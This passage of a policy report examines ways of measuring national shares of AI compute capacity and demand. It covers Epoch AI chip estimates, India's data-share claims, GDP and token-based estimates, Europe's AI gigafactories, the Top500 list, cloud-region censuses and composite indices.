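An alternative is to estimate all the chips a developer can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) does this for five American developers. Its estimates cover chips used for research, training and inference, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
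| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of the evidence varies by developer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of models Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave almost the same result, 1.64 million chips. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are difficult to estimate because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips but do not say how many they set aside for advanced AI. The rest go to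 cloud customers or to tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

These estimates cannot yet produce national shares. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says the project's scope includes the Chinese laboratories, but the work started with American companies because Epoch AI's researchers know them better. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, but the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It has also agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, whose roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents are nearly half of SpaceXAI's total in the table.

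The larger problem for measuring training demand is that the totals include inference. Epoch AI finds that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training, compared with $1.8 billion for inference according to press reports that Epoch AI found. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Developers with many customers may therefore have a much larger share of AI use than of training, and the split between training and inference can change within a year.

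Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that these five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20 to 30% of the running total, and the laboratories at Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for video, biology and recommendations, though Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown.

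The September medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's running capacity of 16 million. If all five companies divided their compute as OpenAI did, research and training at the leading American developers took about 19% of world capacity. If a tenth of that went to final runs, those runs took about 2%. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's proportions to four others, but the figures for Grok 4 suggest a similar scale. At 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H100-equivalents could complete Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and its developer had 615,000 by the end of 2025. National shares of final-run FLOP therefore cover a very small part of what the world's AI chips do.

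### Where the runs took place

The database assigns a training run to the country of the organisation that developed the model, wherever the machines were. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of the database, has separate columns for the cloud company that supplied the compute and the data centre. An analyst could use these to sort runs by location, but developers seldom give enough detail. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They found no public sign of which chips the developer had used for at least 40% of these models, let alone where those chips were.

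Mistral is the clearest documented case. Its two models account for about three quarters of the 3% attributed to the rest of the world, and the calculation assigns them to France. Yet Mistral trained on machines belonging to CoreWeave, the American company that rents out chips at Øvrebø. CoreWeave operates in more than one country, so knowing the supplier does not show where the training took place either.

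Chinese developers have also had access to compute abroad. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, describes cloud companies in Singapore and Malaysia as a channel for Chinese-owned buyers. American regulators closed this channel to new purchases in May 2026. The analysis is weak evidence of how much training took place there. A developer's nationality also does not establish the origin of its chips. Ríos and colleagues found that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic processors, but still alongside Nvidia's.

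Assigning a training run to the developer's country is still the right choice for the capacity-to-demand ratio, because the ratio is meant to show reliance on machines abroad. The database can show, for example, that French developers trained large models, but not which country's machines they used, so it does not show which government or company could have stopped them.

The ratio also cannot show what a country needs. Germany, Japan and India have no model on the list of the largest, so they have no ratio, however much their companies and public services use AI. For the world outside the United States and China, the method makes a surplus almost inevitable. If those countries together hosted a hypothetical 10% of AI capacity, their ratio would be 2.9, and counting the two Gemini models as shared with Britain would lower it to 1.6. Either ratio would reflect how few large developers these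 countries have, and would not be evidence that they have ample chips.

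## Demand estimated from GDP, data, tokens and surveys of need

Most countries have no developer large enough to appear in the records of training compute, so their governments have to estimate their share of demand in other ways. Some use the country's share of the world's data or of world GDP. Others measure how much people use AI, or ask researchers and companies how much compute they need. These figures are easier to get than training compute but are often only weakly related to it, and the same country can appear severely short of capacity by one measure and nearly self-sufficient by another.

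### India's share of the world's data

*Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government, compares India's share of the data hosted worldwide (nearly 20%) with its share of data-centre capacity (3%). The Office describes the paper as explanatory, not a formal policy position. Using the data share as D and the capacity share as K gives a capacity-to-demand ratio of about 0.15, which means India has about a seventh of the capacity that would match its share of demand.

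Jain took both numbers from Deloitte's *Attracting AI Data Centre Infrastructure Investment in India* (2025), whose footnote cites only a magazine article, Fortune India's *The Coming Data Centre Boom* (2024). Before that article appeared, Das (2024), in *India generates 20% of the world's data*, had attributed the 20% to Santhosh Viswanathan of Intel, which sells data-centre processors. Neither Jain nor Deloitte's footnote explains how anyone measured the 20%.

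The wording also varies. India's Economic Survey, an annual government report, repeated the comparison in January 2026, citing the industry association Nasscom, according to Deccan Herald's *Economic Survey 2025-26 large growth opportunity in data centres says Nasscom*. Other versions appear in Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom* and in *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila.

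| Source | India has about 20% of the world's | but only |
|---|---|---|
| Das | data generated | 2% of data centres |
| Deloitte, on India | data hosted | 3% of data-centre capacity |
| Sen | data produced | 1% of data-centre capacity |
| Jain | data hosted | 3% of data-centre capacity |
| Deccan Herald, on the Economic Survey | data generated | 3% of data centres |
| Deloitte, on Asia Pacific | data consumed | less than 5% of data centres |

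Data can be generated, hosted and consumed in different countries. A shopper in Chennai can generate a record that a company stores in Singapore and an analyst reads in London, so it would be a coincidence if India had a fifth of the world total at every stage. The claim that India hosts a fifth is the least plausible of the three. Sen finds that Indian rules keep some banking, health and security data in the country, but that companies store and process most of the rest abroad.

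Estimates of India's share of capacity are not much firmer. Sen sets 1.2 GW in India against a world total of 114 GW, which gives 1%. *Data Centres* (2025), from the rating agency ICRA, puts India at about 3% of a world total of 42 GW, which is nearly the same amount of Indian capacity. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives India about 1.9 GW out of 90 to 100 GW, or about 2%. *Economic Survey flags power, water, GPU bottlenecks* (Padmanabhan, 2026) makes clear that the Economic Survey's 3% refers to the number of data centres, but the underlying figures are about 150 sites out of 11,000, or 1.4%. With the 20% unchanged, capacity shares of 1% to 3% give India a ratio of 0.05 to 0.15. All of these figures cover data centres of every kind, most of which do little AI work.

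Even an accurate data share would be a poor measure of compute demand, because storing data and computing with it are separate activities. Meta trained Llama 2-70B on 2 trillion tokens, which at about four characters a token is roughly 8 terabytes of text and fits on one large hard disk. Training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but a model with a tenth of the parameters would have needed only a tenth of that computation for the same data. A large archive of security footage may need no AI chips at all. Data can also be used outside the country it comes from, so a developer in California can train on Hindi web pages without using any machines in India.

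Sen attributes India's low capacity mainly to weak domestic demand. Most Indian firms use global cloud platforms, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 87% of India's market for rented computing infrastructure, which leaves little reason to build at home. Demand for Indian data centres is therefore weak, but Indian firms' demand for computing may not be. D should include the computing they rent abroad, because the ratio is meant to detect that reliance. Sen also mentions that Indian companies invest little in research and development, which would lower D itself.

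Signed leases are a more direct sign of demand, because a tenant has committed money. According to Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update*, tenants signed leases for 447 MW in India in 2025, 78% of it for AI, up from 23% the year before. But the ratio should count demand from a country's own users, and these leases include foreign companies that compute in India and miss Indian companies that rent elsewhere.

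### Share of GDP

A rule based on GDP assumes that countries need the same amount of AI compute for each euro of output. Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025), in *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, a paper for the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, used such a rule to set a minimum target for France:

French AI capacity = (French GDP ÷ US GDP) × US AI capacity.

The forecast they used puts American data-centre power for AI at 56 GW in 2028. French GDP is about a tenth of American GDP, so France would need 5 to 6 GW, at a cost of €200 billion to €300 billion. They proposed that Europe as a whole have 16% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, in proportion to its share of the world economy. They put this at 20 GW, compared with 0.25 GW when they wrote.

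The ratio of the two GDPs hardly changes from year to year, so the French target depends almost entirely on American AI capacity. The United States had 3.3 GW for AI in 2023, so the same rule would have given France a target of 0.33 GW that year. If American companies build only half of the 56 GW, France's target falls to 2.8 GW, even if the French economy is unchanged.

The European target of 20 GW is harder to reconstruct. It is 16% of 125 GW, but Doan and colleagues also cite a forecast that AI will use about 40 GW worldwide in 2030, out of 130 GW for all data centres. Sixteen per cent of 40 GW is 6.4 GW. The 40 GW figure is also hard to reconcile with the American forecast, in which the United States alone uses 56 GW in 2028. The choice of forecast changes Europe's supposed need by a factor of about three, far more than any dispute over its share of GDP could.

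Doan and colleagues accept that their assumptions are debatable, and say they aim to cover the essential inference needs of the future economy. GDP is a more reasonable guide to demand for inference than for training, because offices, hospitals and factories everywhere may come to use AI, whereas American developers account for about 90% of the training compute in the largest models. Even for inference, the American benchmark is too high, because data centres in the United States serve customers worldwide, including in France. France would therefore need less than a tenth of American capacity to match American use per euro of output.

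Estimates of demand from GDP also depend on the exchange rate used. India produces just under 4% of world output at market exchange rates and more than 8% after adjustment for its lower prices. If its capacity share is 3%, its ratio of capacity share to demand share is about 0.8 by the first measure and below 0.4 by the second, compared with 0.15 when the demand share is estimated from data. Market exchange rates are probably better for compute, because Indian buyers pay world prices for chips.

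An Indian government brief of December 2022, published by the Press Information Bureau, lists Latvia, Moldova, Estonia, Bulgaria and Ukraine among the ten countries with the most data centres relative to their share of world GDP. The brief suggests that access to the EU market and limited enforcement of cybersecurity rules may have drawn more data centres there than domestic needs required. The GDP rule would make these countries some of the world's least dependent, yet none of them has a model on the list of the largest.

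Property consultants reason in a similar way. Cushman & Wakefield estimated in 2024 that India would need another 1.7 to 3.6 GW by 2028, beyond the 2.32 GW already under construction or planned, to align with other major economies, according to Rediff's *India Needs 1.7-3.6 GW Data Center Capacity by 2028*. This kind of estimate doesn't measure demand, because it treats the capacity of other economies of a country's size as that country's "demand", so K/D only compares the country's capacity with theirs.

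### Tokens and users

Token counts at least measure AI use. The China Telecom Research Institute, part of a state-owned company that sells computing services, forecast in September 2026 that China would consume 100 quadrillion tokens that year and more than 35 quintillion in 2030. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported this as growth of nearly tenfold a year, but the two figures imply a 350-fold increase over four years, or about 4.3-fold a year. The forecast for 2026 is more plausible. China was already using 140 trillion tokens a day in March, which would come to 51 quadrillion over a full year, so reaching 100 quadrillion requires rapid but not extraordinary growth.

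Converting tokens into compute requires knowing which models processed them. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so the total for a year is

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × tokens.

The table applies this to the forecast of 100 quadrillion tokens. It keeps the earlier assumption that chips run all year at 40% of their rated speed, although inference seldom reaches 40%.

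| Parameters used per token | FLOP for 100 quadrillion tokens | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 56,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 560,000 |
| 400 billion | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 million |

The largest model in the table needs 57 times as many chips as the smallest to process the same 100 quadrillion tokens. The number needed could be about a tenth more than the Norwegian site at Øvrebø has, or more than five times as many as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

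Tokens also differ in other ways. A model can read the tokens of a question all at once but has to write its answer one token at a time, which leaves chips waiting for data from memory. When customers send the same long document repeatedly, a provider can store the intermediate results and skip most of the computation. Different models also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a model that reasons step by step may write thousands of them before giving a one-line answer.

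Comparisons of token use over time are also unreliable. Doan and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of inference at a given level of performance fell tenfold a year for three years. Li quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who argues for judging token use by efficiency rather than volume and observes that falling costs in China have encouraged people to use more tokens. Part of the growth in token use is therefore a response to lower prices, and compute need not grow at the same rate.

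The Chinese forecast also lacks the matching world total needed for a capacity-to-demand ratio. Even with one, the result would still be a share of inference. The China Telecom Research Institute expects inference to make up 80% of China's computing market by 2029, so token counts may become a fair guide to total AI use, though they would provide little information about training.

Surveys that ask people whether they use AI don't require counting tokens, but they don't measure how much each person uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who leaves several agents running overnight each count as one user. Multiplying each country's percentage of users by its population gives its number of users, which can be used to calculate its share of the world's users. That share would equal its share of compute demand only if the average user in every country needed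 the same amount of compute.

### Stated need

Asking people how much compute they need has the advantage of measuring demand directly in units of compute. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau presented a "compute demand index" for Africa. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that Gitau's research found that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. Gitau wanted to replace vague requests for "more GPUs" with an amount that a donor could supply, and described negotiations with the UN Development Programme in Italy over 1.5 million hours.

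Africa's stated need of 2.5 million GPU-hours a year is small. About 285 GPUs running all year without a break could supply it, and 14 could supply 5% of it. India's public pool of more than 38,000 GPUs could deliver the full amount in under three days. The figure can hardly cover all AI use on the continent, and probably reflects what a limited group of researchers and companies could put to use soon.

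Stated needs can be too low as well as too high, because people who have never had access to large clusters do not plan projects that require them. If each of the 285 GPUs were an H100, Africa's demand would equal about 0.002% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. With a demand share that small, almost any hosted capacity would make the continent look amply supplied.

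The index also ranks countries, and Nigeria comes first because of its many internet users and strong online commerce, which are again indirect signs of demand. Gitau pairs the ranking with a separate index of investment readiness, on which Nigeria does less well because of its power supply and institutions.

Official and commercial forecasts tend to err in the other direction. Padmanabhan reports that the Economic Survey projects about 4 GW of total data-centre capacity in India in 2030, while Jain cites 9.2 GW. Sen found projections from 5 to 17 GW, and considers 5 GW more achievable but 17 GW more desirable for the economy. If an analyst treats 17 GW as India's need, the estimated gap between need and capacity will depend on an ambition for growth.

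### The dispute over Europe's gigafactories

Uncertainty about demand affects Europe's decision on whether to invest billions of euros in the European Commission's April 2025 plan, which includes five "AI gigafactories" for training and running the most advanced models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, which implies a total of roughly €60 billion. Nineteen smaller "AI factories", with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, would serve researchers, start-ups and small companies.

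The Commission sees a shortage of supply and wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, a think tank's submission to the Commission, supports that goal with a McKinsey forecast that European demand for data centres will rise from about 10 GW in 2024 to 35 GW in 2030, mostly because of AI. Tripling 10 GW would give 30 GW, so Europe would still fall short in 2030 even if it met the target early. CFG attributes part of the shortage to slow permits, which often take more than two years. Doan and colleagues note that Mistral, a data-centre customer, warned in June 2024 of a lack of capacity for training models in Europe.

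In *Built for Purpose?* (2025), Julia Hess of the policy institute interface and Felix Sieker of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, question who would use the gigafactories. They argue that only leading AI laboratories generate enough work to fill sites of this size, and that Europe has just one, Mistral. In the United States, such a laboratory usually builds its own site or commits to renting most of one before construction ends. Mistral has already arranged a campus near Paris with the cloud company Fluidstack. Hess and Sieker list its planned first stage at 500,000 H100-equivalents, equal to the combined minimum for all five gigafactories.

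Estimates of training compute support their doubt. At 40% of rated speed, one gigafactory could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. It could repeat the final training runs of both Mistral models on the mid-2025 list in less than a week. Even if those runs used only a tenth of Mistral's research and training compute, the site could do all of that work in less than two months. Newer models need more compute, and the sites would also run finished models for customers, but the gap between one site's capacity and Mistral's training needs is wide. The plan is modest by American standards, however. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than three times the planned minimum for all five sites.

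A supporter of the Commission's plan could argue that past training is a poor guide to demand, because a European developer that could not rent a large cluster left no record of wanting one. Scarce compute may also have kept demand weak, as the World Bank found in poorer countries. Whether this applies to Europe depends on what has held its developers back. Hess and Sieker cite a shortage of talent and tighter limits on training data as well as a lack of compute, and say that the Commission regards compute as decisive. If they are right about talent and data, new chips alone will not produce new laboratories.

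Their alternative is to fill the sites with many smaller customers, such as car makers in Germany or health and media companies in Spain, and to offer them software and technical support along with the chips. They admit that these customers' demand is difficult to assess. The gigafactories would also have to compete with specialist GPU rental companies, which often charge less. Some of these, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a customer worried about American control could avoid it without using a gigafactory.

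Hess and Sieker therefore want every gigafactory bid to include projected workloads and evidence of commitments, such as letters of intent from future customers. McKinsey's 35 GW figure cannot replace that evidence, because it covers every data centre in Europe, including those that private companies will build anyway. Europe could be short of capacity overall and still have too few tenants for these five sites.

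## Capacity measured by supercomputer lists, cloud regions and composite indices

Few governments count the AI chips in their countries, so analysts have estimated the capacity share, K, from lists that exist for other purposes and are not counts of AI chips. The Top500 project ranks supercomputers, cloud companies tell customers where they can rent machines, and several institutes combine figures like these into one score per country.

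### The Top500 list

A supercomputer is a large set of processors linked closely enough to work on one problem, such as a weather forecast. The Top500 has ranked the 500 fastest twice a year since 1993. To enter, an operator or manufacturer runs a standard test called Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations, and submits the speed the machine sustained, known as Rmax. Submission is voluntary, so a machine stays off the list, however fast it is, if its owner never runs the test or keeps the result private.

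The list gives each machine's country, so national shares are easy to calculate. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) cites OECD figures from 2023 that put 32% of the listed machines in China, 25% in the United States and 21% in the European Union. Each machine counts equally in these shares, whatever its speed.

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used the lists from 1995 to 2024 to measure how unequally countries share this capacity. Their measure is the mean log deviation,

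MLD = (1/N) × Σ ln(x̄ / xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the capacity of country i, x̄ is the average and N is the number of countries. It is zero when every country has the same capacity. For two countries that split the total 90 to 10 it is 0.51, and for a split of 99 to 1 it is 1.61. Bianchini and colleagues calculated it for both the number of machines and their speed. They found capacity clustering in a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead and emerging economies barely present. The formula breaks down for a country with no machines, because it would divide by zero. Most countries have none on the list, and leaving them out makes the world look more equal than it is.

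They also added up each country's capacity over the thirty years and found that countries with higher totals published more breakthrough papers combining AI and supercomputing. These totals include machines scrapped long ago, so they reflect past investment and cannot be used as a measure of installed capacity.

Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits of each number. Many scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a machine's Linpack result can be a poor guide to its speed in AI training. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia rates the same chips at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, or 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for the whole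 machine, a fifteenth as much. Japan's older Fugaku, which has no GPUs, sustained 4.4 × 10¹⁷ on Linpack and ranks higher on the Linpack list, although its 16-bit peak is only about a third of ABCI 3.0's. Prabhakar and colleagues add that a place in the ranking does not show whether outside researchers can use the machine.

Most large commercial clusters are missing from the list. Running Linpack takes a cluster away from paying work. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, ten hours on 100,000 chips would cost $2 million. Publishing the result would also reveal to competitors how much computing power the company has. A national laboratory has more reason to enter, because a high rank helps to justify its public funding. Some companies do enter, such as Microsoft, whose Eagle debuted in third place in November 2023. But according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024),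 Colossus, which xAI built in 2024, did not appear on the list, although it had 2.5 times as many GPUs as Frontier, then the top-ranked American machine.

Including private clusters changes the national shares a great deal. Bianchini and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of all AI supercomputers in April 2025 and China about 15%. Some of the difference from the OECD's 25% and 32% comes from the later date and from measuring computing power instead of counting machines, but the estimate also includes the private clusters that do most of the commercial work.

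AI research may depend little on listed machines. In the same study, Bianchini and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of AI papers for terms such as "supercomputer" and found them in only about 1% of papers from 2024. Their search catches roughly two thirds of the cases that reading the full text would find, so the true figure may be nearer 1.5%.

Voluntary entry also allows a country to stop taking part. The Tony Blair Institute reports that China refuses to declare new supercomputers to the list. It also reports that the combined power of the 500 machines grew 2.8-fold in the year since its previous report. A country that began with 30% of that power and submitted nothing new would have dropped to 11%, or less if its older machines fell out of the top 500. Its listed share would have dropped even if it were building as fast as everyone else.

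### The Oxford census of cloud regions

Cloud companies have to tell customers which chips they can rent and where. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Australian National University, used this information to make the first world map of GPUs in the public cloud, which any paying customer can use. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three US companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese companies (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each of their cloud regions offered.

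The classification sorts the chips largely by age. It counts the H100, launched in 2023, and the A100, from 2020, as relevant to training, and the V100, from 2017, as adequate for inference but possibly too slow for training. The other two chips, the H800 and A800, were versions that Nvidia made for China to get round American export controls, and no region offered either. A country's group depends on the best chip available anywhere in it.

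| Group | What the country hosts | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | At least one region with A100s or H100s | 17, counting the United States and China | Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | GPUs, but none newer than the V100 | 13 | Brazil, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None of these chips in the six companies' regions | All the rest | Norway, Finland, United Arab Emirates |

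The groups are meant to show what a government could regulate. A country in the Compute North could require developers to pass an audit before they train a model on its territory. One in the Compute South has less influence over training but could control which finished models run on local machines. A country in the Compute Desert relies on machines under foreign jurisdiction for both training and running models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that this last group includes every lower-income and lower-middle-income country except India, which their table lists as having A100s in one region. Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the chips but falls in the Compute South because the census counts where customers can rent them.

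The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. GPUs were available in 101 regions across 30 countries. The table gives the counts as shares of the world total.

| | All cloud regions | Regions with GPUs | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 (14%) | 22 (22%) | 18 (38%) | 8 (89%) |
| China | 36 (19%) | 27 (27%) | 9 (19%) | 0 |
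| European Union | 29 (16%) | 9 (9%) | 8 (17%) | 1 (11%) |
| India | 9 (5%) | 3 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Rest of the world | 86 (46%) | 40 (40%) | 12 (25%) | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

The European figures are sums of the member states' rows. The EU subtotals printed in the census, 34 regions and 11 with GPUs, are higher than these sums.

The American share ranges from 14% to 89%, depending on which of these columns an analyst takes as K. The H100 column is closest to the capacity that developers wanted for the largest training runs in 2023, but it covers only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. A single new region in Tokyo would have given Japan a tenth of the world total.

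A more serious weakness is that a region counts once whether it holds a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Suppose one country has a single region with 100,000 GPUs and another has three regions with 100 each. The second has 75% of the regions but 0.3% of the chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, partly to find out how much this matters. None could or would give numbers. They generally agreed that American regions probably hold more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so a count of regions understates the American lead. Chinese regions may hold V100s in larger numbers to make up for the chip's lower speed.

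The census also leaves out private clusters, smaller cloud companies, government machines and chips that Nvidia did not design, including Google's TPUs. Finland is in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs. The chips at Øvrebø would not have moved Norway out of that group either, because CoreWeave is not one of the six companies.

The interviews suggest that chips for training cluster in so few places because distance matters little for training, so a cloud company gains more from one very large site than from many small ones. Distance matters more for inference, which may explain why the older V100s are spread more evenly. Japan, Britain and France were exceptions, each having as many regions with A100s as with V100s. They support this explanation because all three have their own developers, some of whom may face legal or political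 obstacles to sending data to the United States.

### The OECD's version

In 2025 the OECD, working with Oxford University Innovation, turned the census into a method for regular use. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* sets out the method, and *The geography of AI compute*, also from the OECD, summarises it. The method covers nine providers that together receive more than 70% of world spending on public cloud services. That figure includes all types of cloud service, so their share of AI chips could be higher or lower.

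The country counts in the summary still come from the 2023 census of six companies. Of the 187 regions, 101 were in OECD member countries. Coincidentally, 101 regions worldwide had GPUs. Thirteen OECD members hosted chips fit for training, four more hosted chips fit only for inference, and the other 21 hosted neither.

The OECD has since changed the method again for the data on its website. A program now queries the providers' systems. It covers seven companies, adding Baidu and the much smaller Exoscale but omitting Huawei, which the OECD plans to include later along with Oracle and CoreWeave. It counts availability zones, which are subdivisions of a region that each contain one or more data centres, and sorts chips into four tiers. In the table, fine-tuning means adjusting a finished model with a smaller amount of further training.

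| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference only | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia2 |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 and M60 |

The OECD's tiers include chips that the Oxford census left out, and the OECD rates the V100 more highly, as fit for fine-tuning. That rating may still be too low, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020. A chip's suitability for training depends on the size of the model and on how many chips the developer can link together. The line between tiers is hard to draw, and the OECD itself lists Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. Tier 1 also covers a wide range of performance. Compared with an H100, an A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second,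 and a B300 performs more than twice as many.

Each zone takes the tier of its best chip, however few of them it has. The OECD's shares also differ from K, because they divide a country's zones in a tier by all of that country's zones. A country whose only zone offers an H100 scores 100% for Tier 1, while a country with 60 such zones out of 100 scores 60%. An analyst who wants K has to divide by the world's zones instead. The result would still depend partly on how finely each company subdivides its regions.

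These counts measure access for ordinary customers well. A university or start-up can use them to see whether it could rent a training chip at home, under domestic law, without negotiating for part of a private cluster. The counts do not show how many chips it could get, at what price, or who controls them. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) extended the Oxford researchers' work to the companies that run the clouds and make the chips.

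### Composite indices

A composite index combines many indicators into one score or framework. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) was the first to benchmark national compute this way. The think tank commissioned the research firm Omdia to collect 25 indicators in seven categories for 55 countries. The 2024 edition covers 67 countries and replaces seven of the indicators with four new ones: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, clean energy and energy independence.

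The index defines compute as storing and transferring data as well as processing it, for AI and for everything else. Some indicators describe machines in place. The first edition counted 29.3 million installed servers in the United States and 15.8 million in China, but a server may contain no AI chip. Other indicators describe the conditions for building and running data centres, such as undersea cables, training courses and power cuts, which average 87 a year in sub-Saharan African countries and one in North America. These conditions do not measure K, but they are more useful for judging vulnerability because they affect how quickly a country could replace foreign machines.

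Forecasts and growth rates can be misleading in an index of capacity, because a country that starts with very little capacity can lead on growth for years and still host almost none. In the 2024 edition, Côte d'Ivoire had the highest projected growth in server revenue of any country.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures AI activity in general, with computing as one part of it. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explain how they combined 42 indicators for 36 countries. Since one cannot add patents to internet speeds, they first convert every indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, a step called normalisation:

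score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

On each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100 and the one with the lowest gets 0. The indicators are grouped into eight pillars. A country's score on a pillar is the weighted average of its indicator scores, and its final score is the weighted average of its pillar scores. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights from 0 to 10. The tool uses the medians by default, but users can change the weights.

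Infrastructure has a weight of 6 out of 35, or 17%. Its four indicators are the number of supercomputers, their combined Rmax, exports of certain semiconductor parts, and internet speed. The first two come from the Top500 and make up about half the pillar, so computing capacity determines only about 9% of a country's final score, and that 9% is subject to the gaps in the Top500. Fattorini and colleagues say they would have given infrastructure more weight with better data, for example on data centres. When a country has no data for an indicator, they give it the median value for all countries, so a country that publishes nothing receives a middling score.

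### How weights and scales change a ranking

A hypothetical index scores countries, including the invented Arden and Belmar, on two indicators. Across these countries, installed capacity ranges from 0 to 1 million H100-equivalents, and the number of software engineers ranges from 5 to 25 per 1,000 workers. Arden has 600,000 H100-equivalents and 9 engineers per 1,000 workers, so it scores 60 and 20. Belmar has 200,000 and 19, so it scores 20 and 70.

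| Weights and scale | Arden | Belmar | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 50%, engineers 50% | 40 | 45 | Belmar |
| Capacity 60%, engineers 40% | 44 | 40 | Arden |
| Capacity 60%, engineers 40%, after the largest country expands to 3 million H100-equivalents | 20 | 32 | Belmar |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from engineers to capacity puts Arden ahead. In the last row, the weights stay at 60 and 40 and neither country's number of chips changes, but Belmar leads again because a third country's expansion has stretched the capacity scale. This cuts Arden's capacity score from 60 to 20 and Belmar's from 20 to 7. Arden hosts three times as much capacity as Belmar in all three rows.

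Any choice of weights also implies a rate of exchange between unlike things. In the second row, one more engineer per 1,000 workers raises a country's final score by two points, as much as installing another 33,000 H100-equivalents. Few people would defend that rate if they saw it stated openly.

Scores in the middle of the Stanford tool's ranking are close together. For 2023, the United States scored 70 and China 40, but only nine points separated Britain in third place from Singapore in tenth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can significantly move countries in the middle and lower ranks. Dividing by population changes the ranking even more, putting Luxembourg first and the United States third. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a later release with fewer indicators, so a country's rank could change between editions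 without any change in the country.

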